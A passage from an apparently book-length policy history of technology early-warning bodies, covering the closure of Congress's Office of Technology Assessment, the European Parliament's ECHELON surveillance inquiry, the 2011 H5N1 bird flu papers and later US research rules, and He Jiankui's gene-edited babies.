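The office needed no special access to write this chapter because a handful of universities did most of the important work and published it, DARPA had issued its plan, and a single workshop could bring together people who knew the field's weaknesses first-hand. But the report came too late to inform Congress's initial decision to fund Strategic Computing. That funding began in fiscal 1984, about a year before the warning appeared.

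### Reports that came too late

Both critics and supporters of the office complained most often that it was slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that its reports too often "came well after the decisions had been made". Neither he nor the other critics the Congressional Research Service quotes on this point named a late report, so the complaint is hard to test.

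The office's work on synthetic fuels shows what they probably had in mind. In June 1980, after the oil shocks of the 1970s, Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to reduce the need for imported oil by subsidising plants that would make fuel from coal and shale. The office published its comparison of synthetic fuels with more efficient cars in September 1982. By then the corporation was two years old, oil prices were falling, and Exxon had abandoned its large shale project in Colorado that May. The comparison would have been most useful in 1979, and by 1982 it could only help lawmakers decide whether to stop the programme. Congress closed the corporation in 1986.

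The office's method partly caused the delay. Outside review and a panel of people who disagreed with one another made its reports hard to dismiss, but each took months. The office needed these steps more than a body that only gave early warnings would have, because it also had to keep the trust of both political parties.

### What evaluators found

In 1978 a House subcommittee that had held hearings on the office called its work essential and said no other part of Congress could duplicate it. A year later Senator Jim Sasser, who chaired the panel that set the office's budget, passed on complaints that its studies were mediocre and ended up "in the warehouse gathering dust". Heritage attacked the Carter paper, but it thought the office's quality controls were as careful as those of its sister agencies and said Congress needed analysis independent of industry, lobbyists and the executive branch.

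The political scientist Bruce Bimber wrote the best-known study, *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), to explain why the office became less partisan as it matured, while many expert agencies become more partisan. He argued that an agency serving the White House answers only to the president and tends to adopt his views, whereas the office had to satisfy many committees and both parties, any of which could harm it. Staying neutral was therefore its safest strategy, but neutrality did not save the office in 1995, since the many members who found it useful had no urgent reason to fight for it. The encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment* similarly concludes that because the office had defined itself as an objective source of information, its defenders struggled to show why the Congressional Research Service could not do the same job.

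Richard Sclove, in a report for the Wilson Center in Washington, argued that the office often failed to foresee what would happen when apparently unrelated technologies interacted, or when one technology set off a chain of social changes. This fault matters more for early warning, and it may have been encouraged by the committee requests that began studies, since these usually concern one technology at a time.

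### The closure in 1995

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut the cost of government, and they started with Congress itself. Ron Packard, who managed the budget bill in the House, told colleagues that the Office of Technology Assessment did good work but that other agencies could do it. The federal audit office, GAO, and the Congressional Research Service both had scientists, and Congress could hire the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisers.

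Senator Daniel Inouye answered that GAO was an organisation of auditors and accountants, and that the Congressional Research Service was busy with members' daily questions. Amo Houghton, the Republican who chaired the office's Board, proposed, as a compromise, cutting 50 of its 190 jobs and a third of its budget and moving the rest to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the two bodies worked too differently and that a merger would damage the Research Service. In the end Congress provided only enough money to close the office.

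Events after OTA closed count against Packard's case. Congress briefly used the National Academies more, then returned to its earlier practice. GAO did not publish a technology assessment until 2002.

The charge of partisanship is harder to settle. Democrats controlled the House from the office's creation until January 1995, and critics pointed out that its reports often suited the party. In a 1980 book the journalist Donald Lambro wrote that its studies followed the interests of Senator Edward Kennedy, and in 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called its missile defence work "pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic congressman, said in 2016 that the office had simply concluded that the technology would not work as claimed. The evidence on missile defence supports Holt more than Helms, and Houghton's support shows that some senior Republicans trusted the office. But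 Peha, who wanted such a body to exist, accepted that even the appearance of bias can be devastating for one.

### What replaced it

Congress asked GAO for a trial assessment in 2001 and set aside up to $500,000. GAO chose to assess the use of fingerprints and other biometrics at the border, consulted 35 outside experts, and published the result in November 2002. By 2019 GAO had produced only 16 technology assessments, although the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment* counts 157 science and technology reports of all kinds over 16 years. In January 2019 GAO set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 people and plans to grow to as many as 140.

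The new team works much like the old office, but faster. Its staff read the literature, interview officials, academics and companies, ask them for documents, and convene experts through the National Academies. They aim to publish within 12 months of starting, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, a network of parliamentary assessment offices.

GAO's work on AI has been limited by what others disclose. In July 2025 it reported that generative AI uses at 11 federal agencies had risen from 32 to 282 in a year, which it could count because agencies must keep inventories of the AI they use. For its April 2025 assessment of generative AI's environmental and human effects, GAO depended on what developers chose to reveal, and it found that companies generally did not report how much energy and water their models used. It listed risks such as unsafe outputs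 and weak cybersecurity but acknowledged that it could say little definite about them, partly because private developers did not disclose key technical information. GAO could not have answered a question that had arisen two months earlier about how a model behaved in a company's own tests.

The 1972 Act gave the office's Board the power to subpoena records, and Congress never repealed the Act. If lawmakers funded the office again and appointed a new Board, that Board could subpoena a developer's test records, and the office would have staff able to interpret them. The Board might still be reluctant to use the power, as its predecessor seems to have been. A company could also fight a subpoena in court, and any records it handed over might stay confidential.

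In 2019 the House approved $6 million to revive the office, but the final budget law left the money out. That October the National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked for advice, recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding a small office under a congressional science adviser. It did not evaluate reviving the old office. Michael McCord, a member of its panel, explained that he did not think a revival was a terrible idea, but that "for 25 years Congress has chosen not to do that". The academy also found that committee staff had fallen by 38 per cent between 1981 and 2015, which left fewer people to read any warning.

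## The European Parliament and the ECHELON surveillance system, 1997–2001

Members of the European Parliament investigating ECHELON had no right to see secrets and no authority over any intelligence agency, whereas the Office of Technology Assessment had drawn on classified documents for its missile defence study. In 2001 the Parliament still concluded that the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly ran a worldwide network that intercepted private and commercial messages, and leaked documents have since confirmed this. The main operators were the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and its British counterpart, Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ).

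### The STOA reports

The Parliament has a technology assessment unit, Scientific and Technological Options Assessment (STOA), which commissions studies from outsiders. In 1996 Glyn Ford, a British member, proposed a study of the technologies states use to control people. Steve Wright of the Omega Foundation, a British research group, wrote it, and STOA published it in January 1998 as *An Appraisal of Technologies of Political Control*. In its two pages on ECHELON, Wright claimed that the NSA routinely intercepted all e-mail, telephone and fax traffic in Europe.

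When members of the Parliament began to ask about ECHELON, the Council, which represents the member governments, replied that it was "not aware of the matters mentioned". Commissioner Martin Bangemann told the Parliament in September 1998 that no government, company or citizen had given the Commission any evidence that the system existed.

STOA then ordered a second study in five parts. The European Parliament hired Nikos Bogonikolos to survey expert opinion on the economic risks and Franck Leprévost to explain encryption. Duncan Campbell (1999), a British journalist who had described ECHELON in the New Statesman in 1988, wrote the best-known part, *Interception Capabilities 2000*. He described how each kind of communication could be tapped and alleged that the network had shifted from spying on the Soviet bloc to industrial espionage, at the expense of the European firms Airbus and Thomson-CSF.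 This allegation did more than anything else to put the subject on the agenda of national parliaments.

### A committee that could only ask

In March 2000 the Greens collected 170 signatures, 13 more than they needed, for a formal committee of inquiry. Such a committee could call officials and demand documents, but only about breaches of Community law, and governments could refuse on grounds of secrecy or national security. The larger political groups preferred a temporary committee, which could investigate any subject but could not compel anyone to cooperate. The Parliament set one up in July 2000 with 36 members and gave it a year to work.

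The legal case for this choice was sound, since the secrecy exemption would have protected the intelligence services anyway. In *The ECHELON Affair*, a history published by the Parliament, Piodi and Mombelli (2014) suspect another motive. An inquiry would inevitably have accused Britain, and nearly all the British members sat in the large groups that opposed one.

The committee questioned journalists, lawyers, engineers, officials and members of national parliaments. Commissioner António Vitorino joked, "I believe in God and in Echelon, but I have never met either." Desmond Perkins, who ran the Commission's encryption unit, was less guarded. He said that the NSA usually checked the Commission's systems, and explained that he had relatives working at the agency. The Commission called his statement a misunderstanding.

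In May 2001 a delegation from the Parliament's ECHELON committee went to Washington. The State Department, the CIA, the NSA and the Commerce Department's Advocacy Center, which helps American firms win foreign contracts, cancelled their meetings with the delegation at the last minute. The delegation met the House intelligence committee, former CIA director James Woolsey, and Jeffrey Richelson, a private researcher who had put declassified NSA documents on the internet. Richelson later sent the Parliament's committee more of these documents.

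### The public evidence

The committee's rapporteur, the German Social Democrat Gerhard Schmid, had to assemble a case from clues. Schmid (2001) explained in *Report on the existence of a global system for the interception* that the case needed evidence that the five countries' agencies intercepted private messages, had stations where satellite physics required them, and worked together unusually closely.

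It was easy to show that the agencies intercepted communications, because the laws governing them allowed it. Official slips and publications showed that they cooperated. In its annual report for 1999–2000, the British parliamentary committee that oversees intelligence praised the "UKUSA agreement" and mentioned that GCHQ had served the NSA's American customers directly when NSA equipment broke down for three days. New Zealand's government described its satellite interception station at Waihopai in a booklet in 2000.

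The name ECHELON appeared in the declassified American documents. A 1991 Navy instruction listed "maintain and operate an ECHELON site" among the duties of a unit at Sugar Grove, West Virginia. None of the documents explained what an ECHELON site was, so Schmid treated them as strong clues but not as proof.

Former employees and journalists filled some of the gaps. Margaret Newsham, who had worked for NSA contractors at Menwith Hill in northern England from 1977 to 1981, said she had discovered the station intercepting a conversation of the US senator Strom Thurmond. The New Zealand writer Nicky Hager had interviewed more than 50 people in or around his country's intelligence service for his 1996 book, the first detailed account of the system. Witnesses disagreed about what the word ECHELON referred to. Newsham and Richelson thought it was a computer network, while the American author James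 Bamford thought it was software.

### How an antenna gives away its purpose

The stations were the strongest part of the case because the agencies could not hide them. From the 1960s, much intercontinental telephone traffic went through the satellites of INTELSAT, an organisation of state telephone companies. These satellites orbit 36,000 kilometres above the equator once a day, so they appear stationary from the ground. A suitable dish anywhere in the area a satellite transmits to, called its footprint, can receive its signals, including messages meant for other countries. INTELSAT's widest beam covered about a third of the Earth, and its satellites were in three groups, each over a different ocean. An eavesdropper who wanted all the traffic needed a dish in view of each group.

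A satellite beam spread over a third of the planet is weak when it arrives, so receiving it takes a large dish. The first communications satellites needed dishes 25 to 30 metres across, and later ones needed 15 to 20 metres. Military dishes seldom exceed 18 metres, and spy satellites send narrow beams that small dishes can pick up. Schmid therefore counted a site as an interception station if it was closed to visitors and had at least two dishes of 18 metres or more. An official admission made these tests unnecessary.

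Morwenstow, on the Cornish coast, shows the full inference. It opened in 1972–73 with two large dishes, and by 2001 it had about 21, three of them 30 metres wide. Their size pointed to INTELSAT. Their direction showed which satellites they were following, because Morwenstow's dishes, unlike those at most stations, stood in the open instead of under white protective domes. The calculation takes only school trigonometry. Let *a* be the angle between due south and the direction of the dish, *L* the latitude of the station, and *D* the difference in longitude between the station and the satellite. Then

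tan *D* = tan *a* × sin *L*

An observer outside the fence at Morwenstow, at 51 degrees north and 4 degrees west, could estimate a satellite's position from the direction of the dish following it. Suppose the dish pointed 69 degrees east of due south, and let *D* be the difference in longitude between the station and the satellite. Then tan *D* = sin 51° × tan 69°, or about 0.78 × 2.61 = 2.0, so *D* is about 64 degrees. This puts the satellite at about 60 degrees east, over the Indian Ocean, where INTELSAT 604 stood in 2001. The observer could check the result against the dish's tilt, which should be only about 7 degrees above the horizon. A second dish pointing 26 degrees west of south, at a tilt of 28 degrees, would be following a satellite over the Atlantic.

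GCHQ, not a telephone company, ran the dishes at Morwenstow, and Britain already had a large public satellite station 110 kilometres away at Goonhilly. The only sensible reason for an intelligence agency to point its own 30-metre dishes at the telephone satellites is to listen to them. Because the early satellites sent everything down in one wide beam, a single dish could pick up all of a satellite's traffic, including calls between two foreign countries.

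In the 1970s INTELSAT added narrower beams for the eastern United States, the western United States, western Europe and east Asia. Morwenstow and an NSA station at Yakima, in Washington State, lay inside two of them, so the same reasoning led to the prediction that a global network would need new stations in the eastern United States and east Asia. Sugar Grove began this work in 1980, and a station opened in Hong Kong in the late 1970s. The locations match the prediction impressively well, but the timing fits less closely than Schmid suggested, because INTELSAT had covered the globe by 1968, about four years before Morwenstow opened. He also had no dish sizes for Yakima or Hong Kong and could not link later satellites to new stations.

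An antenna shows only what a station can receive, not which messages the agency keeps, who reads them or whether a partner gets a copy. The committee depended on witnesses for that information.

### What Schmid accepted and what he rejected

The committee adopted the report on 3 July 2001 by 27 votes to 5. According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Echelon interception system*, the committee had no formal proof but considered the existence of the network "no longer in doubt". This was firmer than Schmid's statement before the work was finished, reported in Telepolis' *Echelon hopelessly overestimated*, that the committee had no hard proof.

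Other parliaments had examined much the same evidence and reached different conclusions. The Belgian and French rapporteurs were convinced that the system existed. The Italian parliament's intelligence committee, which had heard evidence from Italy's secret service, largely ruled out an integrated worldwide system in December 2000. Yet Luigi Ramponi, a former head of that service, had told the magazine Il Mondo in 1998 that he had known about ECHELON while in office. The committee's closeness to the service did not help it, perhaps because the service was protecting its partnership with the Americans.

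Schmid was much more sceptical about what the network could do. He argued that Wright was wrong to claim the NSA intercepted everything, because only between 0.4 and 5 per cent of international communications in central Europe still travelled by satellite. Most went through fibre-optic cables. The five countries could tap these cables only where they came ashore on their own territory, which in Europe meant Britain. He dismissed the idea that submarines routinely tapped cables. He also found that computers could not yet reliably recognise spoken words regardless of who said them, though they could search faxes and e-mails and recognise a particular speaker.

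Schmid also pointed to the shortage of people to read the results, citing Germany's foreign intelligence service. About 800,000 of the roughly 10 million international communications to and from Germany each day went by satellite, and the service searched about 75,000. This is weak evidence about the NSA, which had far more money and staff, and Schmid conceded that other services might have greater capabilities.

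Schmid found no substantiated case of industrial espionage. Press accounts of the best-known alleged cases contradicted each other. Different reports about the German wind turbine maker Enercon, for example, blamed the NSA, the US Commerce Department and a rival firm whose employee had photographed a turbine. Woolsey admitted that the United States spied on European companies, but said it did so to expose bribery and did not pass the information to American firms. Campbell told the committee that the Advocacy Center's successes relied on intercepted messages. Schmid called this speculation and said Campbell's documents did not support it. He still considered the risk of abuse real, and noted that the Center had cancelled the meeting at which it could have responded.

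### The check against Snowden's documents

In June 2013 NSA contractor Edward Snowden gave journalists a large collection of the agency's secret files, including GCHQ material. Most dated from after 2001, so they are more useful for checking the committee's view of the network's future than its account of the 1990s. They are still the best check available on any of the cases from before AI.

The committee was right about the main point. In August 2015, Campbell published an internal NSA history from Yakima in The Intercept. It described FROSTING, a programme the agency set up in 1966 to collect traffic from communications satellites. One half, TRANSIENT, covered Soviet satellites, and the other, ECHELON, covered INTELSAT. Journalists and the public had used the name ECHELON too broadly, for all of the alliance's eavesdropping. Schmid was accurate in writing that "the system or parts of it"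 had carried the name.

Schmid's list of stations also held up. He had classed nine stations still working in 2001 as certain, and eight of them appear on an NSA map of its main satellite interception sites in 2002. The exception is Pine Gap in Australia, which mainly controlled spy satellites. The map also shows Bad Aibling in Bavaria, a British station in Cyprus and Shoal Bay in northern Australia, all three of which he had left as unproven because their dishes were too small or their sizes unknown. His tests therefore produced few false positives but missed real stations, including sites in Thailand, Kenya and Oman that do not appear in his report.

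He was right about speech recognition when he wrote, but by 2004 the NSA was searching recorded conversations for keywords, according to files that The Intercept published in 2015.

Schmid identified the right place for cable interception but underestimated what would happen there. The Guardian reported in June 2013 that GCHQ had attached probes to more than 200 fibre-optic links where transatlantic cables came ashore in Britain, and could process at least 46 of them at once. It had first tested the system at Bude, the station the committee knew as Morwenstow. Schmid had written that the five countries had access to only a very limited share of cable traffic. That may have been true in 2001, but his readers could easily conclude that the spread of fibre would protect them, when it left them more exposed.

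The committee missed the role of other European governments in giving the Americans access to cables. Schmid assumed that foreign agencies generally had no legal way into cables on another state's territory. Documents that the Danish newspaper Information published in 2014 described an NSA programme, RAMPART-A, in which partner countries outside the Five Eyes alliance gave the agency access to cables on their territory. Two Danish journalists had given the committee a clue in January 2001, when they told it that Denmark had cooperated with the United States since 1984. The committee also failed to foresee that GCHQ would hack Belgacom, the Belgian telephone company that served the EU institutions. Der Spiegel reported the hack in 2013, and it made Perkins's remarks about the Commission's security seem less absurd.

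The finding on industrial espionage has held up better than many critics expected. Snowden's files show that the NSA spied on the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, and that the NSA and GCHQ targeted the EU's competition commissioner, Joaquín Almunia. None of the published files shows the NSA giving a foreign company's secrets to an American competitor.

The UKUSA agreement dates from March 1946, not June 1948 as Schmid's report stated. Schmid had relied on historians' interviews with people who had taken part, and the British and American governments did not release the text until 2010.

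### Why so little followed

The Parliament adopted Schmid's resolution on 5 September 2001 by 367 votes to 159, with 34 abstentions. Six days later, terrorists attacked New York and Washington, and European governments became much more interested in gathering intelligence than in restraining it. Piodi and Mombelli write that the attacks stalled the debate. The weakness of the resolution itself was another reason.

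The Parliament had a weak legal basis for acting against ECHELON. Schmid had concluded that a system used purely for state security did not breach EU law, because the treaties left such matters to national governments. It would have broken Community law only if it was used to spy for companies, which he could not prove. The remaining argument concerned privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights, which the United States had not signed. The Parliament could urge Britain and Germany to require that American interception on their soil comply with the Convention, but it could not force them to.

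The governments that might have acted had reasons not to. By Schmid's count, the intelligence services of nine of the fifteen EU countries themselves intercepted civilian communications abroad. Parliament did not consistently oppose interception either. In May 1999, just as STOA released Campbell's study, Parliament approved a Council text on lawful interception of new technologies, according to FECL's *Interception Capabilities 2000* (1999). Its 2001 resolution asked member states to pool their interception resources, and Agence Europe headlined its report *Parliament calls for a European surveillance system to be set up* (2001).

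Members also avoided confronting Britain. The committee's report had recommended that the British authorities explain their role in the alliance, but the resolution left this out. Maurizio Turco, an Italian member, complained that the report established British participation without openly condemning it.

When the Council and the Commission reported back in October 2002, they mostly discussed encryption, network security and a new directive on privacy in electronic communications. The directive required confidentiality but let governments order companies to keep communications data for a limited time. Carlos Coelho, who had chaired the committee, said the report seemed to have been forgotten, and the Parliament's leadership had decided not to promote its publication. In November 2002 the Parliament passed another resolution regretting the lack of action, but it had no more effect than the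 first.

In the ECHELON case, only the last of the four steps from trace to warning failed. The traces were public, people noticed them and read them correctly, and the warning reached an elected parliament. But the parliament had no power over the agencies, and the governments with that power either ran the network or wanted something like it.

Firms and individuals could still act on the warning by encrypting their messages, as the resolution advised. Few did so until after 2013, when large technology companies began to encrypt traffic by default.

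### Whether a parliament can hire the skill

Very little of the technical work needed secret knowledge. INTELSAT published maps of its satellites' footprints on its website, textbooks gave the dish sizes, and the geometry is simple. Any competent satellite engineer could have done the work in a few weeks. Schmid consulted one, Hans Dodel, and used his textbook. A parliament can hire such experts, and analysts now study AI data centres in a similar way, using aerial photographs.

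People who know where to look are hard to hire. Campbell had spent more than twenty years on British signals intelligence, and Hager's interviews took years of winning people's trust. Neither STOA nor the committee could have built up such sources within a twelve-month mandate. STOA bought work that journalists had already done at their own risk. Morwenstow's dishes had been visible since 1972–73, and Campbell described ECHELON in 1988, so detection took about 15 years. The Parliament published nothing on the subject for another ten years.

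Commissioning outside experts is also risky, because the few people who know a secret subject well often campaign for a particular view of it. STOA did not put its papers through scientific review, and it published the Wright study, which claimed total interception, under the Parliament's name. Schmid's committee provided the missing check by hearing Campbell, Hager and Bamford separately, comparing their accounts with the physics of interception, and rejecting the claims about the Advocacy Center. Campbell had by then backed away from the idea of total surveillance.

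Looking for physical installations works only when a technology's users have to build something large in a predictable place. Eavesdroppers had to do this to intercept satellite traffic, but a cable tap can fit inside an ordinary building. Cables already carried most of Europe's international traffic when the committee reported, and none of its experts had a comparable way to find the taps.

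## Bird flu experiments and gene-edited babies, 2011–2018

The ECHELON stations could be spotted because listening to satellites took enormous dishes. A dangerous biology experiment fits on a laboratory bench, and outsiders may see nothing until the scientist discloses it. In 2011 two teams revealed that they had made a deadly bird flu virus able to spread through the air between mammals, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. An expert committee examined the bird flu papers before publication, and a journalist exposed the gene editing, but both acted too late to affect the experiments.

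### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin wanted to know whether it could start to do so easily. Working separately, they made altered viruses that spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Supporters of such work hope it will help health authorities recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses.

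The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, funded both teams, as it confirmed when the papers became controversial. The NIH publishes summaries of its grants, so an outsider might have learned that the two laboratories were studying how flu spreads, but not that either had succeeded.

Fouchier described his result publicly at a flu conference in Malta, held from 11 to 14 September 2011. According to the chronology in Tiki-Toki's *H5N1*, Scientific American reported on the work on 19 September, and New Scientist published an article a week later on how easily someone could engineer a pandemic. Fouchier informed the NIH and the Dutch government on 30 September. If these dates are right, readers of both magazines could learn about the virus before Fouchier formally notified the funder.

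The NIH then turned to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on biological research that people could misuse. According to NSABB (2012), the two teams submitted their manuscripts to the journals Science and Nature that October. A subcommittee read them, and late in the year the full board voted unanimously to recommend publishing the papers without key details. The board feared that someone could use those details to create and release a highly dangerous virus, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. CIDRAP is a research centre at the University of Minnesota with its own news service, and its director, Michael Osterholm, sat on the board.

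### Why the board changed its advice

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012).

The board's official reason was that the new information had "changed the Board's risk/benefit calculation". MDedge reported that the board now thought the data would not immediately allow anyone to misuse the research. Fouchier had already told an open meeting in February that his virus spread less easily and caused less severe disease than the first press reports had suggested.

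The board also had a practical reason for changing its advice. In December it had assumed that the government could remove the sensitive details from the papers and share those details privately with scientists and health officials who needed them. But according to CTV News, withholding information for security reasons triggers US export control laws, which would have made such sharing impossible. One member said after the meeting that the board would have preferred to keep its original advice. The board asked the government to create a way to share such information on a need-to-know basis.

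The board members had the full manuscripts, unpublished data on how the disease was spreading, relevant security information and the views of flu specialists, according to the text in Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012). The public had press reports, some scientists' talks and the board's own explanation of its first decision, which Science published on 31 January. The extra information helped the board, since outsiders could not have judged from a conference talk whether the papers would help an attacker. But because this information was not public, outsiders could not check whether the new evidence justified the reversal.

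After seeing the evidence, Osterholm voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not to publish Fouchier's in full, then sent the NIH a six-page letter complaining about the agenda and the choice of speakers, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*. Maher reported in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that the meeting was closed. Amy Patterson, the NIH's associate director for science policy, replied that some complaints rested on misunderstandings and that Osterholm had not commented on the draft agenda when given the chance (CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012)).

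The arrangement invited suspicion, whoever was right about the agenda, because the NIH had paid for the research, its staff supported the board and organised the meeting, and its director was among those who received the advice. The government accepted the recommendation, and the papers appeared in Nature in May and Science in June.

By the time the board first met about the experiments, the altered viruses already existed in laboratories in Rotterdam and Wisconsin. Withholding details could make it harder for others to copy the work, but it could not prevent an accident in either laboratory. In 2007 the board had proposed that researchers and their institutions assess experiments for possible misuse from the earliest stage. The government had not made this a binding rule, so nobody had to consult the board until there were results to publish.

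### Review at the funding stage, 2012–2026

The government issued its first policy on such research on 29 March 2012, the day the board's second meeting began. It required federal agencies to check the projects they funded against a list of 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of risky experiment. Patterson presented the policy to research universities that June, using the H5N1 papers as the case study (*Dual Use Research of Concern*, 2012). The government issued rules for the universities in 2014.

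In October 2014 the government also paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017 and required a special review of the riskiest proposals before funding them. A 2024 policy was meant to combine these rules. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) objected that funding agencies like the NIH still decided which experiments needed stricter review. An agency that wants a project to go ahead may be slow to class it as dangerous.

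In May 2025 President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

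The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines as work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily and changing which species it infects, so Fouchier's experiment would almost certainly have qualified. The older rules relied on a list of pathogens, but the new policy is based on the possible consequences of the research (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*).

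Before applying for money, a lead researcher must state in writing whether the proposed work meets or could meet the definition. If the work only might meet it, a single government-wide review body examines the plan and should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. Researchers whose work unexpectedly turns dangerous must stop and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or university that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

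This moves the check to before the experiment, which the board lacked in 2011. Several weaknesses remain:

- The system starts with researchers judging their own work. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which they report no danger, but it does not have to audit any.
- The funding agencies set up the review body, and it only makes recommendations. Independent oversight outside the department that funds the work would need an act of Congress, according to Reason.
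- The ban covers only federal money. Universities that take such money must report risky work paid for by others, but the government treats those reports as proprietary business information where appropriate. Laboratories with no federal funds are merely "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks.

According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take new legislation. The review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, with sensitive material removed, so a congressional committee without special access could learn of an approval up to a year after it was granted.

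The American Society for Microbiology, by contrast, argued that the broad categories could stop research the country needs to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue detailed guidance. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects already flagged as potentially dangerous stayed on hold until both were in place, which delayed even research that might pass review.

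### He Jiankui's secret trial

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable a gene called CCR5 in human embryos. HIV normally uses the protein this gene produces to infect cells, so he hoped the children would resist the virus. Any such change can pass to later generations. The medical case was weak, because doctors already had reliable ways to prevent a father with HIV from infecting a child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF).

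Cohen (2019) reconstructed the trial for Science in *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'*. He Jiankui applied for ethics approval at a Shenzhen hospital on 7 March 2017 and met the first couples to discuss consent on 10 June. A first attempt to establish a pregnancy failed. In April 2018 he told several confidants that a woman was pregnant. Twin girls were born that October, although the first news reports put the births in November. The hospital later denied that its ethics committee had met to discuss the trial and said the signatures on the approval were probably forged.

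Outsiders had some evidence of He Jiankui's interests. In July 2017 he described tests on mice, monkeys and more than 300 human embryos at a conference in New York State, and a recording of the talk went on YouTube. He warned that a single failure could destroy the field, but did not mention the trial he had already begun. Other Chinese groups had published work on human embryos that could not develop into babies, so the talk gave no strong reason to suspect that he had gone further. Jennifer Doudna, whose laboratory had helped turn CRISPR into an editing tool, heard him speak at a smaller meeting that January and had no idea of his plans.

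### What the registry showed

He Jiankui wanted to publish in Nature, which required authors to register any human trial in a public database before submitting a paper. On 8 November 2018 he therefore posted a description of the study in China's clinical trial registry, as MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) explains. The babies were then about a month old.

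Antonio Regalado, a reporter for the magazine, found the entry. The documents outlined a plan to edit embryos and transfer them into women, and included data from genetic tests on fetuses as old as 24 weeks. They showed that pregnancies had occurred, but not whether any had led to a birth. He Jiankui declined to comment. Regalado showed the documents to Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist, who confirmed that the aim was to produce a human with altered genes. Other signs were that He Jiankui had recently commissioned a survey of Chinese attitudes to gene editing and hired an American publicist.

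Regalado's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018) appeared in MIT Technology Review on 25 November, 17 days after the registry entry. The Associated Press, which had been preparing its own story with He Jiankui's cooperation, then reported the births. That is a very short delay for detecting a single entry in a public database, and Regalado did what an alert observatory would do. But 20 months had passed since the ethics application, and for nearly all of that time the registry had no entry for the experiment.

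The registry also examined the application. The Chinese news outlet Caixin found that the registry had rejected the study because of gaps in the consent process and research design, and doubts about how the team had run and paid for it (Sixth Tone's *Scientist Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment*). Regalado had still been able to read the entry, which might have been hidden if the registry had shown only approved studies.

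### The people who knew

The public had no evidence of what He Jiankui was doing, but many people had direct knowledge of it. Ryan Ferrell, the publicist, listed about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected before it became public. Cohen describes a wide range of reactions among them.

Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor who had helped write an influential American report on gene editing, learned in January 2018 of He Jiankui's plan to create gene-edited babies. Porteus spent at least half an hour explaining why it was wrong and left believing he had talked the scientist out of it. Rudolf Jaenisch of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had called the idea "nuts" and heard nothing more. Stephen Quake, who had supervised He Jiankui at Stanford, advised against the experiment and urged him to get proper approval. After learning of the pregnancy, Quake wrote back, "Wow, that's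 quite an achievement!"

Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He Jiankui's company, warned He that he was risking the child's health. Mello also wrote that he would "rather not be kept in the loop", but he stayed on as an adviser. Choi and Marchione (2019) reported in *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* that this became public only because reporters obtained Mello's emails from the University of Massachusetts through a public records request.

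Michael Deem of Rice University, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate, sat in on the first consent meeting. The news site STAT later reported that Deem had regularly received data about the trial, which his lawyers denied (Williams, *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*). Stanford cleared its three researchers of wrongdoing but did not publish details of its review. One of them, the bioethicist William Hurlbut, had tried for months to change He Jiankui's mind. Hurlbut told the Associated Press that "many people knew, many people encouraged him."

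Porteus heard about the plan three months before He Jiankui announced the pregnancy, and a warning to Chinese health officials then might have prevented the twins' conception. By April 2018 it was too late for that, but a warning might still have prevented a second pregnancy, which He Jiankui revealed that November. Most of He Jiankui's confidants probably believed that private criticism was enough, or that somebody had properly approved the trial.

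Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, found that scientists who publicly explained their silence said they were unsure of He Jiankui's intentions, felt bound by confidentiality, and had no obvious international body to tell. These are weak excuses for people who knew about a pregnancy, since they could have written to his university or the Chinese health ministry. But the excuses show why oversight bodies cannot count on insiders to report what they know. A named office that accepts reports in confidence, and a professional duty to use it, would have removed much of the doubt about what to do.

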